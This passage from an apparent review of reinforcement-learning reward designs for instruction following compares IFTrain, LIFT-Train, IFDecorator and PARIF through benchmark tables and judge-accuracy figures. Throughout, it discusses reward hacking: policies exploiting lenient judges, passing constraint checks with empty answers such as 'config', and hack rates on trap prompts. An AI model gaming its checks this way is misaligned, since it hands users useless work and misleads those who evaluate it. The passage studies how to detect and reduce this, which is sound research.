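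Each recipe helped most on the tests closest to its own reward. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B after 180 steps, on a scale of 0 to 100, with the change from the starting model in brackets.

| Benchmark | Before | IFTrain (checks only) | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 (+5.2) | 72.3 (+1.1) |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 (+16.0) | 27.8 (+0.8) |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 (+2.8) | 82.2 (+39.9) |
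| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 (−1.8) | 40.1 (+0.9) |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 (−0.8) | 32.7 (+0.3) |

LIFT-Train changed scores by at most 1.1 points on benchmarks other than its own. The paper describes the changes on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench as small improvements, but differences of this size could easily be chance. A safer reading is that the training did not hurt performance on those benchmarks and taught the policy almost nothing about IFBench's constraints.

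The gain of 39.9 points on LIFT-Bench also needs some discounting. The same program generated the training and test prompts, and the same judge, Gemma-4-31B, scored both, so any mistake that the policy learned to exploit would raise its test score as well. Compared with human labels on 305 pairs of a requirement and a response, the judge reached a macro-F1 of 0.73, the average of its F1 scores for valid and invalid responses. It recognised 221 of the 227 valid responses but accepted more than half of the invalid ones. These false passes are the more worrying kind of error because GRPO tends to amplify them.

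Dividing the text into sections helped the judge, which normally receives one requirement and only the passage that requirement governs. When Goldstein's team gave it the whole request and the whole response instead, its macro-F1 fell to 0.54, and it accepted 68 of the 78 invalid responses. A second judge, Qwen2.5-32B, also improved, from 0.44 to 0.56, when it was given only the relevant passage. Developers who use checklists could do the same whenever a criterion applies to an identifiable part of the text.

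It is harder to tell whether the content requirements prevented the short, empty answers of the IFTrain run, because even the version of LIFT-Train in IFTrain's format has different topics and constraints. The released version of LIFT-Train has no rules like "no word more than four times", which favour very short answers. A cleaner experiment would add judged requirements for the content of each answer to IFTrain's own prompts and change nothing else.

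### Checks of intent and correctness

A judge model can also test directly whether a response does what the user wanted. In IFDecorator, the training framework of Guo and colleagues, a response earns a reward of 1 if it passes every programmatic check, every judged criterion and a separate intent check, and 0 otherwise. For the intent check, a judge model extracts the purpose of the instruction and decides whether the response fulfils it.

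With such a rule, all four responses to the sky prompt get zero, because B fails the intent check and the other three break a constraint. The policy then learns nothing from the group. To make such groups less common, Guo's team built its training set by adding constraints to a prompt until a model could meet them sometimes but not always. This left 3,625 prompts, far fewer than in the other experiments, but the policy can learn from a larger share of them.

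Guo's team credits the intent check with reducing the hack rate on its trap prompts from 14.53% to 7.60%. The scores below are for the full framework. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was the judge for every model, including when it was itself the model being trained. The last column gives the average score on 12 tests of general ability.

| Policy | IFEval | FollowBench | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
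| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.6 → 83.7 | 52.0 → 56.1 | 67.0 → 67.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.9 → 80.2 | 53.5 → 56.5 | 56.4 → 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.2 → 85.4 | 63.3 → 64.3 | 83.4 → 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 79.5 → 87.4 | 62.6 → 66.8 | 75.3 → 75.3 |

Scores on MT-Bench, which has a judge rate answers to ordinary requests, also rose slightly for all four policies. By contrast, Pyatkin's checks-only policy lost a third of its AlpacaEval score, though the prompts and the length of training also differed. The check seems to reduce constraint satisfaction somewhat, since a policy trained without it reached 90.0 on IFEval.

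Mu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PARIF*, use a graded version of the same idea. In the first of two training stages, the reward is

r = F · C · (λ₁v₁ + … + λₘvₘ) / m

F is 1 if a judge finds the response readable and free of known tricks, and 0 otherwise. C is the judge's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how correctly the response answers the original question. Each vᵢ is the result of one programmatic check and has weight λᵢ = 1 − 0.3pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the group's rollouts that pass the check. A constraint that every rollout meets therefore has weight 0.7, and one that almost none meet has weight close to 1.

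If the judge gives A, C and D full marks for correctness and B zero, sky responses A to D receive rewards of 0.58, 0, 0.37 and 0.18. Unlike Pyatkin's bonus, the product puts B last however many constraints the prompt has. A moderately lenient judge would still leave B below A, because B scores 0.81 on the checks and would need more than 0.72 for correctness to overtake A.

The second stage adds mathematics and constraints that only a judge can assess, and requires a response to pass all its checks. It also scales the reward for the policy's reasoning by the average probability of the answer that follows, to keep the reasoning and answer consistent. This probability is another likelihood signal, but an answer that fails a check still gets no reward, even if it is probable.

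Mu and colleagues tested three policies built from Qwen3-8B, one of them their own. Light-IF, a competing method, applies reinforcement learning to constraints that code can check. WritingBench uses a small critic model to rate general writing from 1 to 10.

| Policy | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.7 | 31.0 | 7.50 |
| Light-IF | 89.4 | 40.1 | 6.80 |
| IFDecorator | 85.5 | 26.2 | 7.73 |
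| PARIF | 89.8 | 39.1 | 7.80 |

PARIF came within a point of Light-IF on IFBench, but its writing score rose while Light-IF's fell. This is the most encouraging evidence that a quality signal can be added without much loss of constraint satisfaction, but the comparison is weakly controlled because the methods use different data and training procedures. Mu's team didn't report a run without F and C, so the correctness score may explain only part of the result. Replacing the judge, Qwen3-32B, with either of two other models left the IFBench score between 37.1 and 39.5, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on one particular judge.

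The judge takes the most compute, so PARIF runs the readability test first and has the judge check correctness only if the response passes. Mu's team still lists the computational demand as a limitation. PARIF also shows the judge the original question without the constraints, so that the judge doesn't follow them. As a result, the judge may treat an answer as incomplete when the user asked for a short one.

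A policy could also learn to exploit an intent or correctness judge, as happened with GPT-4o-mini in the medical experiment. Neither study compared its judge's verdicts with those of a stronger panel during training.

### The cost in constraint satisfaction

IFBench is the only test with results for all these designs, if Mu's measurement is used for IFDecorator. The table shows how many points each design's IFBench score changed from its starting model.

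| Design | Checks alone | With quality signal | Extra model during training | Preference labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model bonus (Pyatkin and colleagues) | +19.1 | +4.5 | Reward model, 8 billion parameters | Yes |
| CALIF (Yoon and colleagues) | +18.0 | +7.7 | None | No |
| LIFT-Train (Goldstein and colleagues) | +16.0 | +0.8 | Judge, 31 billion | No |
| IFDecorator (Guo and colleagues) | not tested | −4.8 | Judge, 32 billion | No |
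| PARIF (Mu and colleagues) | not tested | +8.1 | Judge, 32 billion | No |

The rows can't be used to rank the designs, because the starting models, prompts and amounts of training all differ. For instance, LIFT-Train's small gain is probably due as much to its training prompts as to the weight on content. On the Tülu model, where the starting points match, the reward-model bonus and CALIF both ended at about 30.

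The first two columns also overstate the sacrifice, because part of the gain from checks alone comes from responses like "config", which count as successes on IFBench but are useless to the person who asked. A fairer measure would count only responses that both meet the constraint and answer the request. None of these studies reports that figure, although Yoon's team has both scores for every response and could compute it.

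Only the reward-model bonus and OpenAI's rule-based rewards need preference labels. The others need no new ones, though they still benefit from the earlier preference training of their judges and starting policies. No one has tested whether fresh human labels would protect quality better than a judge or a likelihood range. Pyatkin's formula would make the experiment fairly simple. The prompts and checks would stay fixed, while S would come first from a reward model trained only on people's choices and then from one trained on a judge's.
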